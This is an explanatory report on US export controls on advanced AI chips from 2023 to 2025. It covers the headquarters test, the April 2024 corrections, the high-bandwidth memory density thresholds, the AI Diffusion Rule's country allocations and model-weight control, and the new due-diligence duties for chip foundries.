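The new rule extended the chip controls beyond China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 lists those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 lists those under arms embargoes. BIS left out countries that also appear in Groups A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners. The newly covered countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

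BIS wanted to make it harder to pass chips on to China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI, but it did not intend to stop most sales to the added countries. It would review applications for destinations outside Macau and the arms embargo group (D:5) with a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A company supplying a data centre in Riyadh therefore had to apply for a licence and wait, but could expect to receive one.

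From November 2023, a supplier also needed a licence to sell controlled chips in the rest of the world if it knew that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. A Chinese cloud company could have put A100s in a building in Frankfurt without breaking the earlier rule, which applied only to shipments to China.

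The test depends on facts about ownership that chip sellers may struggle to get. BIS also did not settle what "headquartered" meant. A firm might, for example, have its registered office in Singapore, its managers in Shenzhen and its shares held by a Cayman Islands holding company. BIS asked for comments on the definition and on whether companies could find the information they needed, but exporters had to apply the test before it had answered either question.

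The new rule also still allowed a Chinese company to rent computing time from a data centre that someone else owned, without acquiring any chips. BIS wrote that it was concerned about this and asked cloud companies how they could tell that a customer was developing a powerful AI model. According to Export Compliance Daily, Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, told reporters that the rules reflected a better understanding of legal workarounds but did not deal with cloud access.

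BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to match the new destinations and the headquarters test. The wider rule was hard for contract chip factories to apply, because they make chips to other companies' designs and may not know how the finished product will perform. BIS told them to watch for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A factory that knew a Chinese company had ordered such a chip had to assume that it probably needed a licence, unless it found evidence to the contrary. BIS returned to the problem in November 2024 with a letter to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

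The wider list of countries also affected companies that only assembled, tested or distributed chips there. BIS issued a temporary general licence for that work, valid until the end of 2025. It applied if neither the company doing the work nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in the restricted countries, as long as the chips were ultimately for use elsewhere. This gave companies about two years to rearrange their supply chains, compared with less than six months under the October 2022 licence.

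### The letter to Nvidia and Raimondo's two statements

Most of the new chip rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia by letter that the requirements applied immediately to data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia informed investors the next day and listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The company lost 25 days in which it could have shipped A800s and H800s to Chinese customers. The letter did not cover the RTX 4090, which Nvidia had not designed for data centres. Other sellers of chips in the same category still had until 17 November under the public rule, unless they had received letters of their own.

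Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters on 16 October, the day before BIS released the rule, that the administration would update the controls "at least annually" to keep up with new technology and attempts to get around them, Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS was less specific in the rule's preamble, writing that it would review the controls continually and that technical limits might need re-evaluation over time.

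Raimondo went further at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that still let China do AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Companies could plan for a yearly revision, but Raimondo's December warning was much harder to plan for, because it meant that a chip could meet every published limit and still lose its market overnight. Taken literally, the warning also applied to almost any chip that Nvidia might design for China, since designers have to consider the limits in order to comply with them. BIS did not act that quickly on the H20, which Nvidia sold in China in 2024. The letter that stopped those sales came sixteen months after Raimondo's speech. Her warning still gave companies a reason to doubt that chips below the limits would stay uncontrolled.

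### The corrections of April 2024

BIS released its next rule on 29 March 2024, and it took effect on 4 April, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Computing Items*. The released text was 166 pages long. The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the rule made substantive changes as well as corrections.

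Some of the errors were clerical. The October rule referred to a "Note 4" to 3A090 that BIS had deleted while drafting, and BIS now had to remove the reference from 3A090 and ten other entries. BIS had also written kilopascals instead of pascals in an entry for chipmaking equipment, which made a pressure figure a thousand times too high. A faulty drafting instruction had deleted one sentence from the encryption rules and repeated another. Exporters could probably have guessed what BIS meant in most cases.

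Other errors changed what companies could ship. The entry for computers, 4A090, was supposed to have a paragraph for machines containing 3A090.b chips, but BIS had left it blank by mistake. Read literally, 4A090 covered a server with a 3A090.a chip but not one with a 3A090.b chip. A company might therefore have had to notify BIS before sending a 3A090.b chip to China but not before sending a computer containing one. The gap lasted about four and a half months. BIS had also accidentally omitted masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which factories use to print the finest circuits, from several controls on chipmaking equipment.

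The most serious mistake came from an attempt to make the rules easier to use. In October 2022 BIS had controlled any item elsewhere on the Commerce Control List that reached the 3A090 or 4A090 limits, and left exporters to identify those items. Many companies objected that their compliance systems could not handle an item that belonged to one entry but followed the rules of another. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine entries, to cover products that reached the limits. Exporters had to put the new code on their export filings.

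When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved these products into the .z paragraphs, it accidentally removed some of their older controls. BIS gave the example of 4A003, an entry for powerful computers that need a licence for export to every country except Canada. If such a computer contained a 3A090 chip, it moved to 4A003.z, where only the new chip controls applied, and those did not cover exports to most US allies. Adding a restricted AI chip could therefore remove the licence requirement for exporting a computer to many countries. BIS restored the older controls in twelve entries. It also wanted to prevent anyone from inserting a chip just to qualify a product for the new licence exception.

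### One exception becomes two

BIS split the NAC exception because it covered two different procedures. Exporters to China and other D:5 countries had to notify BIS and wait. Exporters to the other restricted countries, such as Vietnam, could use the exception without notifying BIS, even though its title included the word "Notified". From April 2024, NAC covered only exports that required notification, and a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered the rest, as well as transfers within a single country.

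The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the notification duty at the same time. The October text required notice before exports to Macau or a D:5 country, but it was unclear whether exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere also required notice. BIS now said that they did, wherever the subsidiary was.

In October BIS had also written that an exporter making several shipments needed to notify it only before the first, but had not said whether this covered a second customer or a much larger order. Under the April text, one notification covered later shipments only if they went to the same end user, contained the same items and stayed within the quantity and value the exporter had stated. Exporters could use estimates of future sales for those figures, but they needed a purchase order for every shipment.

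Exporters also had to supply the chip's TPP, its density, and a data sheet or other document showing how its maker had designed and marketed it. BIS listed three events that would stop the 25-day clock: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, and a computer failure lasting several days.

BIS also relaxed some of its review policies. Under its controls on restricted end uses and on the activities of Americans, it moved applications for less sensitive chips (all 3A090 chips except data-centre chips in paragraph a) from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But it did not amend the separate regional stability policy, which still carried a presumption of denial for 3A090 chips going to China. An exporter whose notification had failed had to work out which policy applied to its licence application.

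The April rule made one large change for makers of chipmaking equipment by adding a paragraph that covers indirect exports. Suppliers had asked about sending a part to a factory in a third country when they knew the part would end up in a Chinese company's chipmaking machine, and BIS answered that this required a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024) presented this and the notification duty for computers as clarifications. But the rule gave shipments already under way about a month's grace if they would now need a licence or could no longer use an exception. BIS would not have needed that grace period if the rule had only explained existing duties.

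### Approved data centres

Because the list of countries had grown, data-centre builders in the Gulf and Central Asia depended on licences that BIS generally meant to grant. On 30 September 2024, BIS announced an extension of its validated end user programme that allowed it to approve data centres in advance. Since 2007, the programme had let exporters ship certain goods to named companies in China and India without a separate licence each time.

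Data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence could now apply for the same status, unless the country was under a US arms embargo. Applicants had to tell BIS about their owners, customers, and physical and computer security, and accept inspections by US officials. BIS would consult the other export control agencies and could seek assurances from the host government. Once approved, a data centre could receive controlled chips without a new licence for each order.

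The programme took effect on 2 October 2024. It offered the most to operators that expected to buy chips repeatedly, because one demanding application could cover many orders. They had little time to use the original version, because BIS rewrote the programme in the worldwide licensing rule it released in January 2025.

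## December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory

The October 2023 formulas did not include memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and still sell it in China without a licence. On 2 December 2024 BIS set its first limit on memory speed in a new paragraph, 3A090.c, which applied to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately but not to finished chips such as the H20.

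### How memory limits AI work

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read from memory the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a record of the conversation so far. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that in most such work, memory speed limits how fast the model can produce tokens, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

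Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all, and serves one user. Dividing the memory bandwidth by 70 gives the most tokens a chip could produce per second, if we ignore the record of the conversation:

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but it could be almost a fifth faster on this task. The H100 is faster when a chip serves many users at once, because the processor can then read each weight once and use it for several answers. The H100 also has the advantage in training, which involves more calculation for each byte read.

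Engineers call this growing problem the "memory wall". According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), the peak computing speed of AI servers rose about 60,000-fold in 20 years, while the speed of ordinary memory rose about 100-fold. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) predicts that the gap will keep widening. A review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that future gains will depend more on reducing data movement than on faster arithmetic. A threshold based only on arithmetic speed therefore captures less of a chip's usefulness over time.

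### Why BIS controlled the part

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the memory itself, rather than adding a memory limit to the test for finished chips, because it was now also trying to slow China's production of its own AI chips. The TPP thresholds cannot do that, because a processor that Huawei designs and has made in China never crosses a border on its way to a Chinese buyer. The memory in such chips, however, was usually imported. BIS wrote in the preamble to the new rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that China's own advanced chips relied on imported HBM.

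Manufacturers make HBM separately from the processor and join the two during packaging, so HBM can be sold on its own. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, and three companies make 97% of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. BIS therefore had few sellers to watch. Because two of the three are Korean, the control depends heavily on the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which BIS extended to HBM.

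### The formula in 3A090.c

BIS controls HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)

HBM falls under 3A090.c if the result is greater than 2. If the stack sits inside a package, the exporter uses the package's bandwidth and area. The control applies even if the memory does not follow the industry's official HBM standards.

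HBM3, the generation in the H100, shows how this works. Each of its data connections carries up to 6.4 gigabits per second, and a stack has 1,024 of them. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes:

6.4 × 1,024 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s

The area of a stack of SK Hynix's HBM3 can be calculated from the memory's storage density, which Patel and colleagues give as 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. Each layer holds 16 gigabits, so it covers about 100 square millimetres. The layers lie on top of one another, so the whole stack covers about the same area.

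819 ÷ 100 = 8.2 GB/s per mm²

That is about four times the threshold. The finished stack is a little larger than one layer, but it would have to cover 410 square millimetres to bring the figure down to 2. The same calculation for other generations uses the peak connection speeds in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. HBM4 has 2,048 connections, according to Siemens (2026), and the others have 1,024.

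| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) | Area at which density falls to 3.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 154 | 93 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 230 | 140 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 410 | 248 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 627 | 380 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 621 |

The last column matters for the licence exception described below.

BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold and that ordinary memory chips did not. New generations of HBM are faster for their size, so they exceed the threshold by more, and BIS does not have to change it to cover them. The threshold could still become outdated if Chinese factories learn to make the memory it restricts. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, was producing HBM comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016.

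BIS used density for HBM for much the same reason as it had for processors. A limit of 500 GB/s per stack, for example, would have caught HBM3, but a maker could have avoided it by replacing each stack with two half-sized ones carrying 410 GB/s each. The smaller stacks would have the same density as the original, 8.2 GB/s per square millimeter.

### Who needs a licence

The licence requirement for HBM covers fewer countries than the rest of 3A090. It applies to Macau and D:5 countries such as China, but not to countries such as Vietnam. BIS also applied the headquarters test of October 2023, so a supplier needs a licence to sell HBM to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world.

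BIS applied a presumption of denial to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country and to their subsidiaries. It applied a presumption of approval to foreign companies' plants in China, such as a US firm's packaging site. BIS did not let exporters ship HBM under NAC or ACA, the two license exceptions for less sensitive chips, because a buyer could build the memory into a more powerful product.

### Memory already joined to a processor

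3A090.c does not apply to HBM packaged with a processor if the "dominant function" of the combined product is processing. The exporter instead tests the whole product against the TPP and density limits in paragraphs a and b. HBM attached only to a chip that controls the memory remains under paragraph c. *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, states the exclusion for HBM packaged with a processor the wrong way round.

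BIS argued that the existing limits on finished products were enough to control the memory installed in them, but those limits set no limit on memory. Samsung would now need a licence to sell HBM3 to a Chinese chip designer, and would probably not get one, while Nvidia could still ship the same generation of memory to China inside an H20. This makes sense as a way to stop China from building its own chips, but less sense as a way to limit how much AI work China can do, which was also one of BIS's aims.

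The exclusion also gave smugglers a loophole. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove and reuse the memory. These products arguably fail the "dominant function" test, since nobody buys them for their processors, but BIS did not say how to judge which function is dominant. Patel and colleagues described the trade as continuing in August 2025. AI Frontiers reports that their firm, SemiAnalysis, later judged it contained because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

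### License Exception HBM

BIS created an exception for some older HBM, mainly so that US and allied companies could keep using packaging plants in China. It covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS did not explain that figure, but it probably meant to separate HBM2 from later generations. An HBM2 stack covers about 92 square millimetres, so a version running at 256 GB/s has a density of 2.8 and qualifies. The fastest HBM2 runs at 307 GB/s, which gives a density of 3.34, just over the limit. HBM3 has a density of about 8, far above it.

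The seller must be headquartered in the United States or an allied country in Group A:5, and must not have a parent company based in Macau or a D:5 country. For a shipment to China, the company that designed the finished chip has to buy the memory directly, and the seller has to send it straight to the packaging site without a distributor. BIS also excluded packaging at plants that make advanced chips in Macau or a D:5 country.

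What happens next depends on who owns the packaging site:

| Packaging site | What must happen after packaging |
|---|---|
| US or allied company | The site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the chip's designer |
| Any other company, including a Chinese one | The site returns the finished products to the seller, which counts the memory units before sending them on |

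The finished product generally cannot exceed the 3A090 limits. If a seller sends 1,000 stacks to a Chinese-owned site and gets back products containing 985, the gap is 1.5%. If the gap exceeds 1%, the seller must stop supplying that site and that designer until it finds an explanation. If the seller cannot find one, it must report the gap to BIS within 60 days of discovering it. BIS expected only about ten such reports a year.

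BIS contradicted itself on who could use the exception. One passage of the preamble described packaging sites that US or allied companies own and operate, and Baker McKenzie told clients the exception was limited to those sites. The binding text also allows other sites, on the stricter terms in the table. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice on how exporters should file these shipments, follows the binding text.

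BIS also extended its temporary licence for assembly, testing and distribution to cover HBM until the end of 2026. The law firm Covington noticed that the licence lifted the requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, but HBM is subject to the one in section 742.6(a)(6)(i)(B). Read literally, the licence had no effect on HBM. Covington thought this was a drafting error that BIS might correct later, but until then a company using the licence for HBM had to rely on what BIS had evidently meant.

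### The rest of the package

The other changes mostly concerned chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Some of the machines etch the tiny vertical holes that connect the layers of an HBM stack.

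Two new foreign direct product rules extended US control over equipment made abroad. The first covers the more sensitive machines when the seller knows they are going to Macau or a D:5 country. The second covers a wider range of machines when the deal involves any of 16 organisations that BIS marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, including affiliates of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

Both rules go further than earlier ones because a machine can now fall under them merely by containing a chip made with US tools, and BIS presumes that every chip is made with them. A European company's etching machine could therefore fall under US jurisdiction because of one small controller chip. BIS limited this reach by exempting exports from countries that have similar controls of their own.

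BIS also had to repair an older threshold. Since October 2022 it had restricted supplies to Chinese factories making advanced memory, which it identified by the spacing of the circuits, 18 nanometres or less. Manufacturers could store more data in the same area by stacking layers, as they do in HBM, without reducing that spacing. BIS replaced the test with two others, and a factory's memory now counts as advanced if it meets either:

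- Each memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres.
- The chip or stack stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The limit in the second test is in gigabits per square millimetre, but a note to the test requires capacity to be measured in gigabytes, each equal to eight gigabits. A 24-gigabyte HBM3 stack covering 100 square millimetres stores 0.24 gigabytes, or 1.92 gigabits, per square millimetre, which is well above the limit. Anyone who forgot to convert gigabytes to gigabits would conclude that the stack was below the limit.

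On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, and changed 14 existing entries. Exporters had asked BIS to name the factories that made advanced chips. Part of this revision therefore made compliance easier, because a company can check a name against a list much more reliably than it can work out what a factory produces.

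BIS added eight "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead with a deal. One is a new customer whose senior managers also work for a company on the Entity List. Another is a factory connected by a bridge or tunnel to a building where advanced chips are made. In that case, the seller must treat the two buildings as one unless BIS has issued a written opinion about the factory.

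The last change concerned software keys, the codes that let a customer use or renew a program. BIS explained that exporting a key requires the same permission as exporting the software it unlocks. If BIS adds a Chinese chip designer to the Entity List halfway through a subscription, the supplier may need a licence to send the renewal key, even though the customer already has the program installed. BIS called this a clarification, but suppliers that had treated keys differently had to change their practice immediately.

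BIS made all these changes before it had finished answering the comments on its October 2023 and April 2024 rules. It also deleted the paragraph on indirect exports of equipment parts that it had added eight months earlier, in April, and rewrote the surrounding text to cover the same subject more clearly.

### Four weeks to comply

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | BIS released the rules and they took effect. Exporters had to follow most of the Entity List additions, the red flags and the software-key provision at once |
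| 5 December 2024 | The rules appeared in the Federal Register |
| 31 December 2024 | Exporters had to comply with the controls on HBM and equipment, the new foreign direct product rules and the Footnote 5 restrictions |
| 31 January 2025 | Public comments were due |

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect on 2 December, but sellers did not have to comply until 31 December, and Chinese companies reportedly used the interval to stockpile HBM.

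On the first day, a memory maker with customers in China had to check those customers against the new names and look for the new red flags. It then had to calculate the density of each HBM product, find out where each buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered, and decide whether a licence exception applied. To use License Exception HBM, it had to arrange with the packaging site for written confirmations or the return of goods. Shipments from the United States under the exception also needed a new code, C71, in the export filing, and invoices had to identify the memory as 3A090.c.

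If no exception applied, the company had to apply for a licence. BIS has 90 days to act on an application, so even a company that applied on 3 December might not have had an answer until March. In practice, many companies could either ship before 31 December or stop and wait. BIS expected the whole rule to add only 75 applications a year, perhaps because it assumed that few sellers would apply for licences it was likely to refuse.

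Most of this work came from the new controls, and a company would have faced it even if BIS had never revised a rule before. Some came only from revising existing rules. BIS moved several kinds of equipment from one control-list entry, 3B001, to a new one, 3B993. For certain annealing machines, which heat silicon wafers, it said the technical scope had not changed. The makers of those machines still had to update their records and check which licensing rules applied to the new code.

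The clause protecting shipments already under way set its cut-off after the control began to apply on 31 December 2024. It covered goods that were on a carrier heading for a port on 6 January 2025, as long as they reached their destination by 3 February. Read literally, it protected HBM that left the factory on 3 January. In October 2022 BIS had made the opposite mistake, setting the cut-off too early.

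Companies had until 31 January to comment on such problems. BIS amended the December rule on 15 January, before the comment period closed, as part of another package that it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025).

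## January 2025: worldwide licensing and new duties for chip foundries

In January 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips to the whole world. It also required the factories that make advanced chips to find out what they were making. BIS published the two rules on 15 and 16 January, in the last week of the Biden administration. Together with the HBM rule of 2 December, they made three interim final rules in just over six weeks (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).

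### A licence for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the two, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any destination. Until then, most exporters had needed one only for the countries BIS had listed in October 2023, or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in Taiwan and sold to Brazil came under US licensing. The old list of countries still applied to the less powerful chips in 3A090.b.

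Companies had until 15 May to comply, and the Commerce Department dropped enforcement two days before that date, so the system never came into full operation. BIS had planned to treat countries in three groups:

| Group | Members | Treatment of 3A090.a chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, if they gave certain promises |
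| Embargoed | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | No change: presumption of denial |
| All others | Including Poland, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil | Licence required, with a limit on the total for each country |

A buyer in a partner country could use a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the partner group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. The buyer and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in a partner country, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company did not qualify.

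Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the third group, although exporters had previously needed no licence to send AI chips to local companies there.

### The limits, counted in chips

BIS set the limits for the third group in TPP, added up over all the chips that buyers received. Each country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so the allocation converts as follows:

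1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

The other limits are also close to round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose the number of chips first and then converted it to TPP.

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country allocation doubled after government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
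| Approved national data-centre operator, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved national data-centre operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Because BIS measured allocations in computing power, a country's allocation would have covered fewer chips as chips got faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allocation would have covered about 21,900 of them.

The small-order exception, Low Processing Performance, would have suited a university or a small company. A Polish university buying 1,000 H100s would have used 15.8 million TPP, well within its yearly limit. The exporter would have had to get a certificate from the university and send BIS a copy within 30 days. But the exception covered only direct sales to the final owner, and many small buyers get their hardware through distributors.

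Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards the country's allocation. BIS would presume approval until the allocation ran out, then refuse further applications. It planned to track the total through the purchase orders attached to applications, so the allocation would have gone to whoever applied first. Five orders of 10,000 H100s in the spring of 2025 would have used up a country's allocation through the end of 2027. If the country's government gave the United States security assurances, BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100%.

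BIS did not make clear when chips began to count against a country's allocation. It wrote in the preamble that exports would count from 13 January 2025, when the rule took effect. But the binding text counted chips "licensed" to each country, and exporters to Poland did not need licences until May. Sellers could not tell whether shipments to Poland between January and May would use up part of its allocation.

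### Approved data-centre operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and split it in two in January 2025.

A company headquartered in a partner country could apply for universal status, which allowed it to build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries with a single authorisation. The main condition was that most of its computing power stayed in partner countries:

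- No more than 25% could be outside them.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside them.
- A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

A US cloud company that owned chips equal to a million H100s could have placed 250,000 outside the partner countries, with up to 70,000 in India, for example. India's allocation was only 49,900, and chips sent to approved operators did not count towards it. The fixed country limit therefore mattered much less where a large US cloud company was willing to build.

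Other companies could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. BIS set these operators' limits about a year behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need, and raised the limits every quarter until 2027. Because these limits were more generous than the fixed country allocation, BIS hoped buyers would join the programme, where it could set security conditions.

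The conditions required data centres to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for cloud services that handle unclassified data. They could not have windows in the main server areas, and they needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains.

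The controls themselves created much of this work. But about three months after the October programme opened, an operator that had already started an application under it had to choose between two kinds of status and check its plans against a new list of 19 conditions.

### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled AI model weights for the first time. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. A new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS did not control published weights because it judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks.

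Companies based in partner countries could receive controlled weights without a licence and, if they met security conditions, store them in most other countries. BIS would review licence applications for companies based elsewhere with a presumption of denial. The control also covered weights produced abroad on controlled chips, so a French developer that trained a large model on Nvidia hardware in France would have had to follow US rules before sending the weights to Brazil. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

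A second test would have let the threshold rise without a new rule, unlike the TPP limits in 3A090. BIS excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If a developer published a model equal to one trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer have needed a licence. Developers would have had to compare their models with the best published one, using a set of common benchmarks or government guidance.

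The chip allocation was less restrictive than BIS suggested when it wrote that buyers could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". If 49,900 H100s ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, they would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months:

49,900 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

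A single buyer would have had to hold the country's whole allocation in one place. But the limit would have kept that buyer behind the leading developers only as long as they kept building larger clusters.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had based its earlier controls on the risk that even a few chips could help China's military. It based worldwide licensing on concerns about large clusters in other countries. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and a thief who copies the finished weights can send them anywhere. BIS concluded that such clusters should be in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. It also again cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

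The October 2023 headquarters test already covered those subsidiaries, but it depended on the seller knowing who owned the buyer. Worldwide licensing would have let officials review a large order before the chips shipped. This was an advantage over the earlier rule, though BIS could have gained some of it by requiring notice of large orders without capping a friendly country's purchases.

Industry objected mainly to those limits. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, argued that the rule would cause American companies to lose foreign markets to competitors. They warned that countries unable to buy enough American chips would look for others, and that China would eventually supply them. The association also complained that the government had rushed out such a large change without proper consultation, days before a new president took office.

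On the day BIS released the rule, two European commissioners said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. The rule also fitted badly with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely between countries, because a firm might have needed US permission to move its servers from Berlin to Warsaw.

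The argument about competitors depends on how soon China could export comparable chips in large numbers. In early 2025 Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for customers in China, so buyers turned away by the United States had few alternatives. The risk was greater in the long term, because countries planning data centres for the 2030s had a reason to avoid relying on a supplier that might restrict them again.

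Nvidia had a weaker case when it complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. A card such as the RTX 4090 did come under the worldwide requirement, but BIS also extended the Advanced Computing Authorized exception to everywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. Sellers could use it for gaming cards without applying for a licence or notifying BIS.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

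BIS wrote its second rule after Huawei obtained chips made in Taiwan. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, found silicon made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC informed the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

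In November BIS sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, telling it to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced technology from 11 November. The letter did not bind other foundries (contract chip factories).

Foundries already had the warning sign that BIS gave them in October 2023, more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it explained why this had not been enough:

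- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still reach the 3A090 limits.
- A customer can order a smaller piece of silicon and have another company package several pieces together.
- A contract may stop the foundry from examining the customer's design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

BIS wrote that the risk of a designer misdescribing its chips "is not hypothetical". Around the same time, it added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two were in Singapore.

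### How the presumption works

Before the foundry rule, a foundry could generally accept a customer's figures for a chip unless it saw a warning sign. Under the rule, it must presume that the chip is restricted until it has evidence from a source that BIS trusts. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* identifies two kinds of company with this duty: the "front-end fabricators" that print circuits on silicon wafers, and the outsourced companies that assemble, package and test the chips afterwards.

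The company first checks how the chip was made. The presumption covers any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology, or with non-planar transistors. That includes processors for phones, laptops and cars as well as AI chips.

The company must then presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, which rules out the exclusion and exceptions for gaming chips. Unless the company can overcome this presumption, it needs a licence or a suitable exception to ship the chip to any country, even if the chip is really for a phone.

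It can overcome the presumption in three ways, a list that BIS narrowed in 2026:

| Who provides the evidence | What they must confirm |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised chip designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries | The finished product has few enough transistors |
| An approved packaging company | The finished product has few enough transistors |

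BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved packaging companies. TSMC is on the packaging list.

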